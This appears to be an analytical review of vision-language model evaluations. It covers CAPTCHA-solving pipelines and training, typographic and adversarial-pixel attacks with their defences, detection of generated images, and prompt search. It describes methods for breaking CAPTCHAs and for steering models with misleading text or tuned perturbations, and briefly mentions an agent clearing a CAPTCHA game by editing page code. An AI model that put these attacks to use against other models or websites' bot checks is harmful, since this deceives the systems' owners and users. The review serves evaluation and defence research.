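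## What the same models do with added steps, tools or training

An attacker whose prompts fail can still split a puzzle into several model calls, add a tool such as an object detector, or train the model on similar puzzles. A model combined with added steps or tools, called a solver pipeline, often scores far higher than the model alone, but the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test.

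### Two results for Click_Order

Published scores differ on Click_Order, where the solver clicks icons in the order shown in a reference picture. The seven configurations that Wang and colleagues tested averaged below 20%, and GPT-5 scored 10% with the optimised prompt. Song and colleagues tested their own pipeline on Click_Order puzzles from the same benchmark. They report 85% for the pipeline and 55% for plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, which returned coordinates without written reasoning.

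These figures could all be right. The seven scores in Wang and colleagues' test average below 20%, so they add up to less than 140 points. With GPT-5 at 10%, Gemini could have scored 55% there too, as long as the other five models averaged less than 15%. But Wang and colleagues describe the type as hard for every model, which makes such a high score unlikely.

The two teams also share two other puzzle types, and there the differences don't all point the same way.

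| Type | Wang and colleagues, plain models | Song and colleagues, plain Gemini 2.5 Pro | Song and colleagues, pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click_Order | Average below 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Geometry_Click | Average around 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Select_Animal | Gemini 2.5 Pro above 90% | 43% | 90% |

On Select_Animal, the same model did far worse in Song and colleagues' test, so that test wasn't easier on every task. The difference is probably due to the answer format. Wang and colleagues asked for the numbers of the grid cells containing the animal, whereas Song and colleagues' plain model had to return click coordinates.

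Both teams required coordinates for Click_Order, so target size may matter more there. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original benchmark accepts an answer only if every click lands within a set distance of its icon, in the right order. If Song and colleagues used hand-marked regions for the borrowed puzzles, as they did in their own benchmark, the targets may have been larger.

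A modest difference in target size could account for the whole gap. If a puzzle has four icons and a model's clicks scatter around each one in a bell curve, the model must land each click 56% of the time to solve 10% of puzzles, and 86% of the time to solve 55%. Making the accepted radius 1.55 times as large would raise the solve rate from 10% to 55% with no improvement in aim.

The samples were also tiny. Wang and colleagues had ten Click_Order puzzles, and a single run on ten can't give the 55% that Song and colleagues report for plain Gemini. Song and colleagues may have had 20 puzzles or run the same ten twice. Two runs of ten are more likely, because their other two scores for plain Gemini fit the puzzle counts in Wang and colleagues' set (9 out of 15 and 13 out of 30). If so, the pipeline's 30-point gain amounts to only three puzzles out of ten.

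### Extra steps around the same model

Several teams have measured a model with and without added steps, tools or training. Song and colleagues built their pipeline largely from prompted model calls. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *CAPTURE*, cropped the picture and added two prompts. Sun and colleagues had the model draw a text diagram of the scene before acting. Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER Strike*, added a trained object detector, and Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, trained the model.

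| What the team added | Model | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted modules (Song and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8% | 83.6% |
| Prompted modules (Song and colleagues) | OpenAI o3 | 11.9% | 78.4% |
| Cropping and two prompts (Zhang and Zhou) | Average of 11 models | 33.3% | 47.0% |
| Text diagram (Sun and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 46.8% |
| Detector's list of objects (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 19.6% | 69.6% |
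| Detector and further steps (Qi and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 19.6% | 93.2% |
| Training (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.3% | 84.2% |

The teams used different puzzles, so the table isn't a ranking of the methods. The figures for Song, Zhang and Qi are averages of their published scores across puzzle types or CAPTCHA providers.

Song and colleagues' pipeline first decides whether a puzzle is a grid. If it is, a prompted model rewrites the picture as a table of symbols. Otherwise, another module turns a description of the objects into coordinates. A checker then looks for incoherent reasoning before the pipeline clicks. Song and colleagues report an average of 83.9%, using the better of two versions for each puzzle type. The version built on Gemini averages 83.6% alone.

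The version built on o3 gained the most, solving 93% of the IconCrush puzzles compared with 3.7% for plain o3. On six of the seven puzzle types, the o3 and Gemini versions scored within four points of each other, although plain Gemini had beaten plain o3 by at least 37 points on each. The components that both versions share, rather than o3 itself, may therefore be responsible for much of the success in locating objects. Running the o3 version with every module restricted to o3 would show how much of the gain comes from o3.

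In their abstract, Zhang and Zhou report an improvement of up to 69%. That figure is in percentage points and applies to only one of 25 types, slider puzzles, where the score rose from 10.8% to 80.3%, a relative gain of almost 650%. The other 24 types gained about 11 points on average, and one of them, adding up darts, fell by two points.

In that test, the models also described where a slider should go instead of moving it. For free-form answers, the scorer checked for the expected words. The original prompt was "Please directly solve this CAPTCHA", but one of the added prompts asks for a careful description of the picture. A fuller description could match more of the expected words even if the model recognized nothing more in the picture. The collection has 61,464 puzzles, but each model probably answered only 20 to 40 of each type, since most scores are multiples of 1/38 or 1/21.

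Sun and colleagues' text diagram is closer to a prompt than to a tool. The model has to state exactly how many objects there are, mark their positions with symbols in a box, and list their colours and relations underneath. Two further steps check the planned click on an enlarged crop and on altered copies of the puzzle. Removing the diagram lowered the score by 17.6 points, removing the crops by 10 and removing the altered copies by 12. The altered copies also give the model extra attempts at the same puzzle, so repetition might explain part of their benefit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test this.

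Their main comparison is weaker than these figures. They report a rise of 21.8 points over an ordinary browser agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They say they ran that agent and two other baselines themselves, but the scores and costs of all three are identical to those Luo and colleagues published in 2025. An independent rerun would be very unlikely to match three costs to the nearest ten cents. Luo and colleagues showed each agent every puzzle type once, so their 25% for Gemini probably means 5 out of 20. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 9% to 49%, which includes the pipeline's 46.8%.

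### Adding a trained detector

Qi and colleagues studied CAPTCHAs that show coloured shapes and letters and ask, for example, for the object directly below the letter T. They trained a detector on pictures from the same six providers they tested. The detector lists each object's shape, colour, orientation and centre coordinates. Adding this list to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average from 19.6% to 69.6%, and they conclude that most of the model's errors without the list were perceptual.

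But the list also removes the need to work out coordinates. Poor aim, which GPT-4o also showed in the darknet study, could explain many of its failures here. To test this, evaluators could draw numbered boxes around the objects, without naming them, and ask the model for a number. If GPT-4o's score rose to about 70%, its problem would be coordinates. If it stayed near 20%, the more likely cause would be recognition or reasoning.

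The remaining steps raised the average to 93.2%, slightly above the 92.3% average of ten human participants. Software picks out the attributes named in the question, discards objects that don't match, and uses geometry to find what lies below or to the left of a reference object. The model then receives a prompt written for that kind of question. By then only a few candidates may remain, and Qi and colleagues note that the model can often choose from the list without using the picture. The 93.2% is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-4o can see, though it is strong evidence that these CAPTCHAs no longer protect a website.

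### Halligan's two averages

*Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents Halligan, a pipeline that treats solving a CAPTCHA as a search problem. A model turns the instruction into a goal and the picture into a set of possible answers, and the pipeline searches for the answer that best fits the goal. Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 stored puzzles of 26 types, and 70.6% of puzzles from live sites over 30 days. GPT-5 also averaged 60.7% in Wang and colleagues' test, but the match is a coincidence because the puzzles were different.

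Chen and colleagues later ran the released version of Halligan on the same benchmark of 26 puzzle types, and its scores averaged only 38.7%. The largest known drop was on hCaptcha, from the 82% listed by Song and colleagues to 2%. A drop that large suggests that something in the setup broke, perhaps because the model or the puzzle page had changed. Many parts of a pipeline can fail, so a low score on a rerun is no better evidence that the model lacks an ability than a low score from a prompt.

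The search helped with some of the puzzles that are hardest for plain models. On Baidu's rotation CAPTCHA, Halligan solved 79% in the rerun, while plain Qwen3-VL-32B solved none. GPT-4o made a similar gain on the rotation puzzles in the darknet study.

### Training the model itself

Chen and colleagues wrote software that generates seven types of CAPTCHA with varied layouts, colours and images. Because each generated CAPTCHA came with its answer, they could produce training data in bulk. They gave the correct answers to a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and had it write out reasoning that led to them. They also collected failed attempts by a smaller model and had the larger one write corrections. The final training data contained about 150,000 solutions, 10,000 corrections and 73,000 examples of ordinary computer use.

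On 1,000 new puzzles of the same seven types, training raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 39.3% to 84.2%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had no such training, scored 56.8% and 59.9%. Training also cut the number of model calls per solved puzzle from 2.3 to 1.4. The largest gain was on slider puzzles, from 14% to 100%.

The slider scores suggest that training sometimes improves a model's use of the controls rather than its vision. OpenAI's computer-use agent solved 81.5% of the puzzles that required clicking on icons but no slider puzzles. Before training, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B solved 65% of the icon puzzles and also no slider puzzles. After training, it solved 88% of the slider puzzles. A model that can find and click an icon probably sees the slider too, but may not know how to drag it the right distance.

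Training can also teach a skill the model didn't have, so the 84.2% doesn't show that a better prompt would have reached the same score. Results on other tasks suggest that much of what the model learned was specific to the seven types. On the 26 real-world types used for Halligan, the average rose only from 31.3% to 42.7%, and scores fell on six types. The 32B model's scores on general computer-use tests stayed about the same, apart from a seven-point gain in recognising page layouts.

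An evaluator who tested only prompts on the untrained model could correctly have reported that none of them worked on most slider puzzles. But this would have been a limit of the model only for an attacker who can't train it. Anyone can download and train Qwen3-VL, and Chen and colleagues have released their code, data and trained models. A limit inferred from prompting an open-weight model therefore gives a website little assurance. With a closed model, an attacker can train only as far as the provider allows, but can still add steps and tools.

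### Do plain scores bound what an agent can do?

Wang and colleagues write that their scores for plain models can "effectively bound the performance of agentic systems", which plan and act over several steps. They argue that perception and reasoning are the bottleneck, so external tools can't recover the answer if a model can't find the right coordinates or count correctly.

The argument holds for tools that only carry out the model's decision, such as software that moves the mouse. Adding a browser can even lower the score. Without one, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50.2% on Wang and colleagues' stored puzzles with direct prompts. As a browser agent, it scored 25% on the benchmark those puzzles came from, though that test included two extra puzzle types and probably used only 20 puzzles.

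Tools that handle part of the visual task can raise a model's score. Qi and colleagues' detector more than tripled GPT-4o's score, and the ring-finding program in the darknet study gave it a perfect score. Both tools could find what the model couldn't, which made the correct answer recoverable. More model calls can also help without an outside tool, if each call handles an easier part of the puzzle.

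None of these results comes from Wang and colleagues' exact puzzles and scoring rules. The closest match is the 85% on Click_Order, but its targets may have been larger. Wang and colleagues plan a direct comparison with engineered solvers.

In their revised paper, they also respond to contrary results from other pipelines. They write that testing a system that breaks a puzzle into steps before calling the model measures "engineered attack capability", not what an off-the-shelf model can do. That distinction is reasonable for comparing models, but it weakens their own claim, because a test that excludes engineered attacks can't set an upper bound on them. Websites need that upper bound because attackers can use whichever solver works best.

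Wang and colleagues' ranking of CAPTCHA types may hold up better than their scores. Sun and colleagues' pipeline still failed repeatedly on Dice_Count, Place_Dot and Click_Order, three of the types that Wang and colleagues call hard. Wang and colleagues also note that Halligan was weaker on continuous movements and 3D puzzles than on choosing from a set of options. A site could reasonably use such a ranking to choose between CAPTCHA types, but not to predict how often a determined attacker would succeed.

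### GPT-6 Astra and the 48-level game

On 7 September 2026, OpenAI researcher Sharif Shameem wrote on X that GPT-6 Astra had beaten all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game by Neal Agarwal that parodies CAPTCHAs. Its levels include finding symbols in the dark with the mouse, parking a driverless car, playing chess against Deep Blue and keeping up with a dance game. Lausson (2026), in *« I'm Not a Robot »*, also attributes the result to an OpenAI engineer.

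How a model gets a full score matters as much as the score. According to unwire.hk's *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026), an agent called Tag had already cleared all 48 levels in March by reading and changing the page's code, while Astra used the normal game interface. The article's headline adds that Astra made no mistakes, but in the post the article reproduces, Shameem wrote only that the model had beaten every level.

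The result shows that a late-2026 model can complete a long and varied series of visual and interactive tasks at least once. One completed game doesn't establish a success rate, because Astra may have failed on earlier attempts and could fail on another run. Shameem's post also doesn't include the prompt or describe any added tools, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the model alone.

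## Prompts for models that must not be deceived

A model defending against deception gets the same prompt for honest and deceptive pictures. A change in wording can therefore help it resist attacks but make the system worse overall by causing more errors on honest pictures.

### Misleading words in the picture

In a typographic attack, someone adds a misleading word to a picture, such as "senior" on a photograph of a young person, and the model reports the word instead of what the picture shows. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found this weakness in both commercial and open models. While testing explanations for it, the researchers reduced the performance loss from 42.07% to 13.90%.

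Attack text lowers some models' scores much more than others'. *SCAM* (2025) tested CLIP-type models, which match pictures to short labels, on pictures with and without attack text. With the text, one OpenAI model's score fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, while a SigLIP model's score fell only from 99.7% to 87.3%.

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt-only defence that told the model to identify and describe suspicious text or logos as part of its answer. Attacks succeeded up to 15% less often than with standard prompts. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that had always worked would still work at least 85% of the time.

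*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports a larger comparison on 8,558 attacked pictures. Each model answered a plain question, then answered it again after inspecting the picture for suspicious text or logos. The paper also tests its own defence, which finds text that might affect the answer and paints irrelevant words over it. The columns for changed answers are calculated from the published rates.

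| Model | Plain question | Inspection prompt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Text replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 52.0% | 8% | 3% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 46.2% | 8% | 6% | 73.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 45.2% | 13% | 1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 71.9% | 4% | 5% | 85.8% |

The inspection prompt barely changed GPT-4.1-mini's overall score, but it corrected roughly 370 wrong answers and made about 435 correct answers wrong. Together, these changes affected nearly a tenth of the pictures.

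The overall scores also depend on the mix of attacks. More than half of the pictures come from one set, SELF, in which a model wrote misleading text to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini lost 4.0 points on SELF but gained on the other three sets, by up to 6.6 points. If the four sets counted equally, its overall loss of 0.8 points would become a gain of about 1.0. LLaVA-OneVision, by contrast, gained on SELF but lost 6.0 points on SCAM's real-world attacks.

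These models can usually recognize the object they misreport. In a separate test on 600 attacked pictures, Lu and colleagues altered only the misleading text. Two models averaged 57.1% before the changes. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised the average to 64.6%, whereas removing or replacing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% on clean pictures. The failure therefore comes mostly from what the words mean, not from the words covering something important.

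The inspection prompt corrected only 19 to 29% of the errors the attacks caused, while replacing the text corrected 68 to 75%. One possible reason is that describing a misleading word makes the model repeat it. Zhang's mirrored photographs showed that open models tend to follow what they have already written, even when the picture contradicts it. Comparing the inspection prompt with a short instruction to ignore all text would test this explanation.

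*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes a vision encoder that, unlike the standard design, takes language instructions directly. An instruction to ignore text made it more robust to typographic attacks.

### When the model needs the text

A model that ignores text in images won't be misled by a false label, but it will also miss road signs. *Read or Ignore?* (2025) tests models on versions of the same scene, one where they must read the text and one where they must ignore it. Recent models and existing defences failed to do both well.

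Lu and colleagues measured the same conflict on 1,000 harmless pictures with questions that require reading. When Qwen2.5-VL edited each picture once and used the new answer, it reached 79.4% accuracy on attacked pictures but kept only 40.5% of its normal reading score. Their full method makes two edits with different words and accepts the new answer only if both edits produce it. With this method, accuracy on attacked pictures fell slightly to 78.0%, but the model kept 80.5% of its reading score.

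They also report no loss on about 3,000 pictures of aircraft, food and everyday objects. The questions about these pictures don't depend on text, and the method leaves a picture alone when it finds no relevant text. This result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the reading test, which is the only one that could reveal the damage.

### Altered pixels and the question asked

An attacker can also change a picture without adding anything a person would notice. With a copy of the model's weights, the attacker can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker raises the probability of a chosen answer. Repeating this over many small steps solves the following problem:

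minimise L(f(x + δ, q), T) over δ, with no pixel value changing by more than 16 out of 255

Here x is the original picture, δ the change to it, q the question, f the model and T the answer the attacker wants. L is small when the model is likely to produce T.

The best change to the picture depends on the question q, because the language model combines the visual tokens with the question's words. Tokens that lead to "unknown" after a question about a car's colour may not do so after a request for a caption. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (2024) adds that the original content of an altered picture often remains more probable in the model's output. If an attacker wants the model to identify a cat as a dog, "cat" may still be the more probable word under a new question.

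In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how well such attacks still work when the question changes. They tried to make OpenFlamingo-9B, an open model, answer "unknown" to every question. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Questions used to tune the attack | General questions | Questions about the picture | Classification | Captions | Overall |
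| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| Ten | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| Ten, altered during tuning | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

The last row is CroPA, the paper's own method. While the attacker adjusts the picture to make the model answer "unknown", a second process adjusts the numerical form of the questions to prevent that answer. The picture therefore has to work against questions that become harder to attack. The attacker then discards the altered questions and uses only the picture.

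As the table shows, a defender shouldn't rely on rewording the question. Rewording defeats most attacks prepared for a single question, but an attacker who expects it can tune the picture on ten questions and succeed nearly three times as often. Adding more questions brought little further gain.

In this table, an attack succeeds only if the model produces exactly the target text, so a failed attack can still result in a wrong colour or a nonsensical caption. An evaluator who wants to know whether rewording the prompt protects users also needs to check how many answers are correct.

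*Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and found similar overall rates of 29%, 61% and 77%. It also improved the attack on another open model, BLIP-2, by starting from changes that make the picture resemble an image generated from the target text. For two target texts, the BLIP-2 results for the older attacks match the Flamingo results to four decimal places, which suggests they were copied by mistake. For the other three texts, the new starting point raised average success from 84% to 91%.

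Adding solved examples to the prompt gave only slight protection. With two example pictures, CroPA's success rate fell from 74% to 70% in the original study and from 77% to 66% in the replication.

Changing the model affected the attack's success much more than changing the prompt. Luo, Gu and colleagues found success rates near zero when they moved attacks between models with very different architectures, and about 10% between the closely related BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The attack therefore mainly threatens systems built on open weights. All the models tested are several years old, so these percentages don't show how vulnerable current frontier models are.

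An attacker can also deliberately make the effect depend on the question. Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Answer It or Not?*, altered 200 photographs so that BLIP-2 would refuse to reveal private details but still answer general questions. The model answered "unknown" to 93.0% of private questions, such as a person's age, while its answers to 92.4% of general questions stayed nearly the same. The CroPA attack, tuned on both kinds of question, blocked 93.8% of the private ones but left only 43.1% of the general answers intact.

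Bai and colleagues tuned the attack on a fifth of the private questions and a twentieth of the general ones, so most of the test questions were new. Assuming all questions count equally, the attack worked on at least about 91% of the new private questions and 92% of the new general ones, even if it worked on every question used for tuning.

They aimed to protect privacy, but the result also matters for security tests. An evaluator who checks a suspicious picture by asking whether it contains a building may get a normal answer and wrongly conclude that the picture is unaltered. The check has to use the same questions as the deployed system.

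### A phrase that improves detection scores

A defender against AI-generated pictures wants to know whether a picture is real. Kachwala, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Guided Thinking for zero-shot detection of AI-generated images*, asked three open models, "Is this image real or AI-generated?" They then prefilled each answer, meaning they wrote its opening words and let the model continue. One version began with "Let's think step by step" and another with "Let's examine the style and the synthesis artifacts".

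The evaluation used three datasets with pictures from 16 generators. D3 contains varied pictures from the web and generated counterparts, DF40 contains faces, and GenImage pairs photographs of objects and animals with generated ones. The scores are macro F1, rounded to whole percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Question only | Step by step | Style and artefacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40% | 42% | 49% |
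| D3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| D3 | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 47% | 47% | 56% |
| DF40 | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| DF40 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 50% | 60% |
| DF40 | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 38% | 58% | 61% |
| GenImage | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45% | 54% | 59% |
| GenImage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43% | 51% | 63% |
| GenImage | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 61% | 57% | 71% |

The artefact phrase gave the best score in eight of the nine rows. The abstract's "up to 24%" improvement is a relative gain over the next best method, from 51% to 63% for Qwen on GenImage. The absolute gain is 12 percentage points over that method and 20 points over the question alone.

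The phrase's position mattered as much as its wording. On a smaller GenImage set, Qwen scored 44.5% with the question alone and 64.8% with the artefact phrase at the start of its answer. It scored only 50.2% with the request in the user's message and 47.3% with a system instruction to begin with the phrase. LLaVA showed a similar pattern, but Llama did better with the request in the user's message. An evaluator who tried only one position could miss most of the gain.

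Small changes in wording had uneven effects. "Let's examine the flaws" scored 5.1 points higher than the original phrase on D3 but 21.2 points lower on DF40. Its DF40 score of 40.0% was also below the 42.3% for the question alone, which contradicts the paper's statement that every prefill consistently beat the baseline.

### Better detection or more suspicion

A higher score can mean that a model has become better at telling real pictures from generated ones, or only that it labels more pictures as generated. The hit rate (the share of generated pictures labeled as generated) and the false-alarm rate (the share of real pictures labeled as generated) together distinguish these two cases.

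Suppose the model gives each picture a degree of suspicion and says "generated" above some threshold. A prompt that urges suspicion can lower the threshold without improving the evidence. Sensitivity measures how far apart the suspicion levels of real and generated pictures are, regardless of the threshold:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. The formula assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for generated and real pictures. A d′ of zero means that the model can't tell the two kinds of picture apart. The table shows three invented prompts, each tested on 100 pictures of each kind.

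| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 30 | 10 | 60% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Urges suspicion | 69 | 40 | 64.5% | 64% | 0.75 |
| Helps the model find evidence | 69 | 10 | 79.5% | 79% | 1.78 |

The second prompt more than doubles the hits and raises both accuracy and macro F1, but sensitivity stays the same. The model has only lowered its threshold for calling a picture generated, so it now mislabels 40 real pictures instead of 10. The third prompt detects as many generated pictures as the second, with no more false alarms than the first.

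Macro F1 doesn't separate the two effects either. It is the average of the F1 scores for "real" and "generated". A label's F1 score is twice the number of times the model used the label correctly, divided by the sum of the number of times it used the label and the number of pictures to which the label applies. On a large set, a model that answers without looking at the pictures can't score above 50%, but it can get closer to 50% by changing how often it says "generated".

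LLaVA's rise from 40% to 49% on D3 may have happened this way. About 80% of the pictures in D3 are generated. A model that ignored the pictures and called a random 36% of them generated would score 40%. If it called a random 68% generated instead, it would score 49%, still without being able to tell the pictures apart.

Qwen needs some ability to score 63% on GenImage, but the prefill may not have increased that ability. If Qwen had a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5% without the prefill, it would have scored 43%, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.68. If the prefill raised those rates to 63% and 37%, the score would rise to 63%, but d′ would stay almost the same, at 0.66. The published scores would also fit a large improvement in sensitivity, for example if Qwen had been guessing before the prefill.

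Kachwala and colleagues report that the artefact phrase raised the hit rate for all 16 generators, but their main results don't include the matching false-alarm rates, which would show which explanation is right. They also count an answer as "real" when it contains both labels, which could affect the balance.

In one example, Qwen described the texture of a generated strawberry as very realistic after the step-by-step phrase and as unusually smooth and uniform after the artefact phrase. The second description led to the right answer. But only a test of the artefact phrase on a photograph of a real strawberry could show whether Qwen had detected a flaw or had become more likely to call any texture suspicious.

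They offer another explanation, based on the model's confidence as it writes. With the question alone, Qwen was more than 85% confident from the start, and its later reasoning hardly changed the score. With a prefill, its confidence dropped early and recovered only at the end, while macro F1 rose. They conclude that the prefill delays the model's choice and lets it gather more evidence. The phrase also helped Llama, but its confidence and performance had no clear link, so this can't explain every case. A gradual shift towards saying "generated" could also produce the rise in macro F1.

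For open models, an evaluator can avoid depending on a single threshold by recording the probability the model assigns to "generated" for each picture, then calculating how often a randomly chosen generated picture gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen real one. A model that can't tell the two apart would score 50%, even if the prompt made it more likely to answer "generated" overall.

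### Other detectors and newer models

It is unclear whether newer models gain from the same phrase. Kachwala and colleagues tested models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and warn that the result may not apply to other models. *SHIELD* covers 24 models, but it tests edited pictures and compares a direct prompt with a step-by-step one, neither of which includes the artefact phrase. Detection accuracy in *SHIELD* generally rose with a model's overall performance. Stronger models may therefore need less help from the prompt, but that comparison can't confirm it.

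Other papers disagree about how much ability a better method could bring out. *ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) found that models do poorly when simply asked to spot distorted anatomy, such as malformed hands. With added steps around them and a few hundred labelled examples per type of flaw, the same unchanged models outperformed fine-tuned models that had used much more data. The paper concludes that the models already have the necessary knowledge. *Task-Model Alignment* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) argues that vision-language models are better suited to judging meaning than to finding pixel-level traces.

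Both views could be right, because a prompt may help with some flaws and not others. A prompt can tell the model to look for visible semantic errors, such as a sixth finger. But the image encoder may discard the faint, regular pattern a generator leaves, and then mentioning artefacts in the prompt would not recover it. Reporting hit rates separately for semantic errors and pixel-level traces would show where the prompt helps.

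### Harmless pictures and informed attackers

False alarms matter more when deceptive pictures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are generated. In the invented example, the prompt that urges suspicion would catch 69 of them but also flag 3,960 real pictures, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. The plain question would catch only 30 but flag 990 real pictures. The suspicious prompt looks better on a balanced test of 100 real and 100 generated pictures, although many services would find it unusable.

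The harmless pictures also have to resemble those that the defence might cause the model to misjudge. For a warning about misleading text, they should include signs, price labels and documents. For a generated-picture detector, they should include heavily edited photographs and smooth studio shots, since a prompt about artefacts could make those look suspicious.

An evaluator should then let the attacker respond to the prompt. Lu and colleagues used existing attack sets, so their results show how the inspection prompt handles attacks not adapted to it. An attacker who knows the prompt warns about words can try pictures instead. Qraitem and colleagues found that brown logos could make a model report brown hair, and that misspellings such as "senors" could stand in for "senior". Their search needed as few as ten sample pictures per class, and an attacker could run it with the defensive prompt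 in place.

Someone posting generated pictures can adapt with even less effort. If they can run the same model and prompt, they can make several pictures and post one that passes, without changing the prompt or editing the pictures. If the detector has a hit rate of 69% and its results are independent, it would catch all ten pictures in a batch only 2.4% of the time, so the attacker would have at least one that passes in nearly 98% of batches.

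## What automated prompt search adds

Wang and colleagues tested one rewritten prompt per CAPTCHA type. Automated prompt optimisation tries many. Most methods follow six steps:

1. Start with a prompt, usually a short one written by hand.
2. Have a language model write variations on it.
3. Run each candidate on sample tasks with known answers and record its score.
4. Keep the better candidates.
5. Have the language model revise them, then return to step 3 until the budget runs out.
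6. Test the winner on a held-out set that played no part in the search.

The budget is usually a number of model answers. Trying 20 prompts on 50 puzzles each takes 1,000.

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024) presented MIPRO, an influential early method, in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*. MIPRO proposes both instructions and solved examples, scores some combinations on small batches, and fits a statistical model to predict which other combinations are worth trying. It beat the methods it was compared with on five of seven text tasks, by up to 13%. Later studies mostly use its second version, MIPROv2.

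### How GEPA searches

A low score doesn't show what is wrong with a prompt, so *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to diagnose the problem and revise the prompt. In each round, GEPA picks a parent prompt from a pool and runs it on a small batch of tasks. It then gives the language model the prompt, the answers, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message. GEPA tests the model's revision on the same batch. If the score improves, GEPA scores the revision on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool. Otherwise, it discards the revision. When the budget runs out, GEPA selects the prompt with the highest average validation score.

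GEPA chooses each parent from the prompts that have the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on more tasks, so the parent isn't always the best prompt so far. On dice puzzles, one prompt might handle side faces well and another printed digits, and GEPA could revise either. On four text tasks, this rule gave Qwen3-8B an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the search always revised the current best prompt.

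Across six text tasks, the prompt optimizer GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 45.2% to 54.9% and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0% to 65.2%. MIPROv2, another optimizer, raised them to 47.8% and 58.7%, respectively. With Qwen3-8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, most of them for validation.

The gains depend heavily on the task. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on two newer models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. It raised Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% on a set of maths problems. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where a question draws on several documents, although GPT-4.1 Mini had gained 31 points there in the original GEPA study. The original system had to write its own search queries, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied the paragraphs, so a better prompt probably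 had less to improve.

### Results on pictures

*Prompt Triage* (Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test on images, ran four search methods on ten open vision-language models and five medical tasks. Each search used 500 training examples, and the final scores come from held-out sets of 104 to 1,586 items. The averages in the table are calculated from the ten models' individual scores because the paper's own averages for the searched prompts don't match those scores. The search method SIMBA can change both instructions and examples.

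| Task | Hand-written prompt | GEPA | SIMBA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about medical scans | 41.8% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Endoscopy findings | 16.8% | 21.3% | 24.3% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.6% |
| Skin tone group | 31.3% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| Skin diagnosis, right answer in top three | 12.9% | 24.9% | 27.4% |

In 45 of the 50 combinations of model and task, at least one of the four search methods beat the hand-written prompt. The hand-written prompts already asked for step-by-step reasoning, so that request can't explain the gains. In the other five combinations, all four methods did worse than the hand-written prompt. One of these was MedGemma, a model already trained on medical material, on chest X-rays. It scored 37.5% with the hand-written prompt and at most 32.7% with the prompts found by search.

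The skin tone gains are much larger than the rest, and probably reflect changes in how the models format their answers more than better image recognition. The model chooses among three labels, "12", "34" and "56", so guessing would be right about a third of the time. With the hand-written prompt, MedGemma scored 1.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored zero. Both scores are far below chance, although Singhvi and colleagues describe MedGemma's rise to 65.7% as a move from "near-random" performance. A model that scores so low is most likely giving its answers in a form the scorer rejects, perhaps a single skin type instead of a pair.

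Most search methods are limited on visual tasks because the language model that revises the prompt isn't given the pictures. It has to infer what the tested model overlooked from the question, the wrong answer and the right answer. In *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a second vision-language model describe the picture from each failed question without being given either answer. The search then compared these descriptions with the errors and added a checklist to the prompt. For charts, the checklist included reading the axes, units and legend before comparing values.

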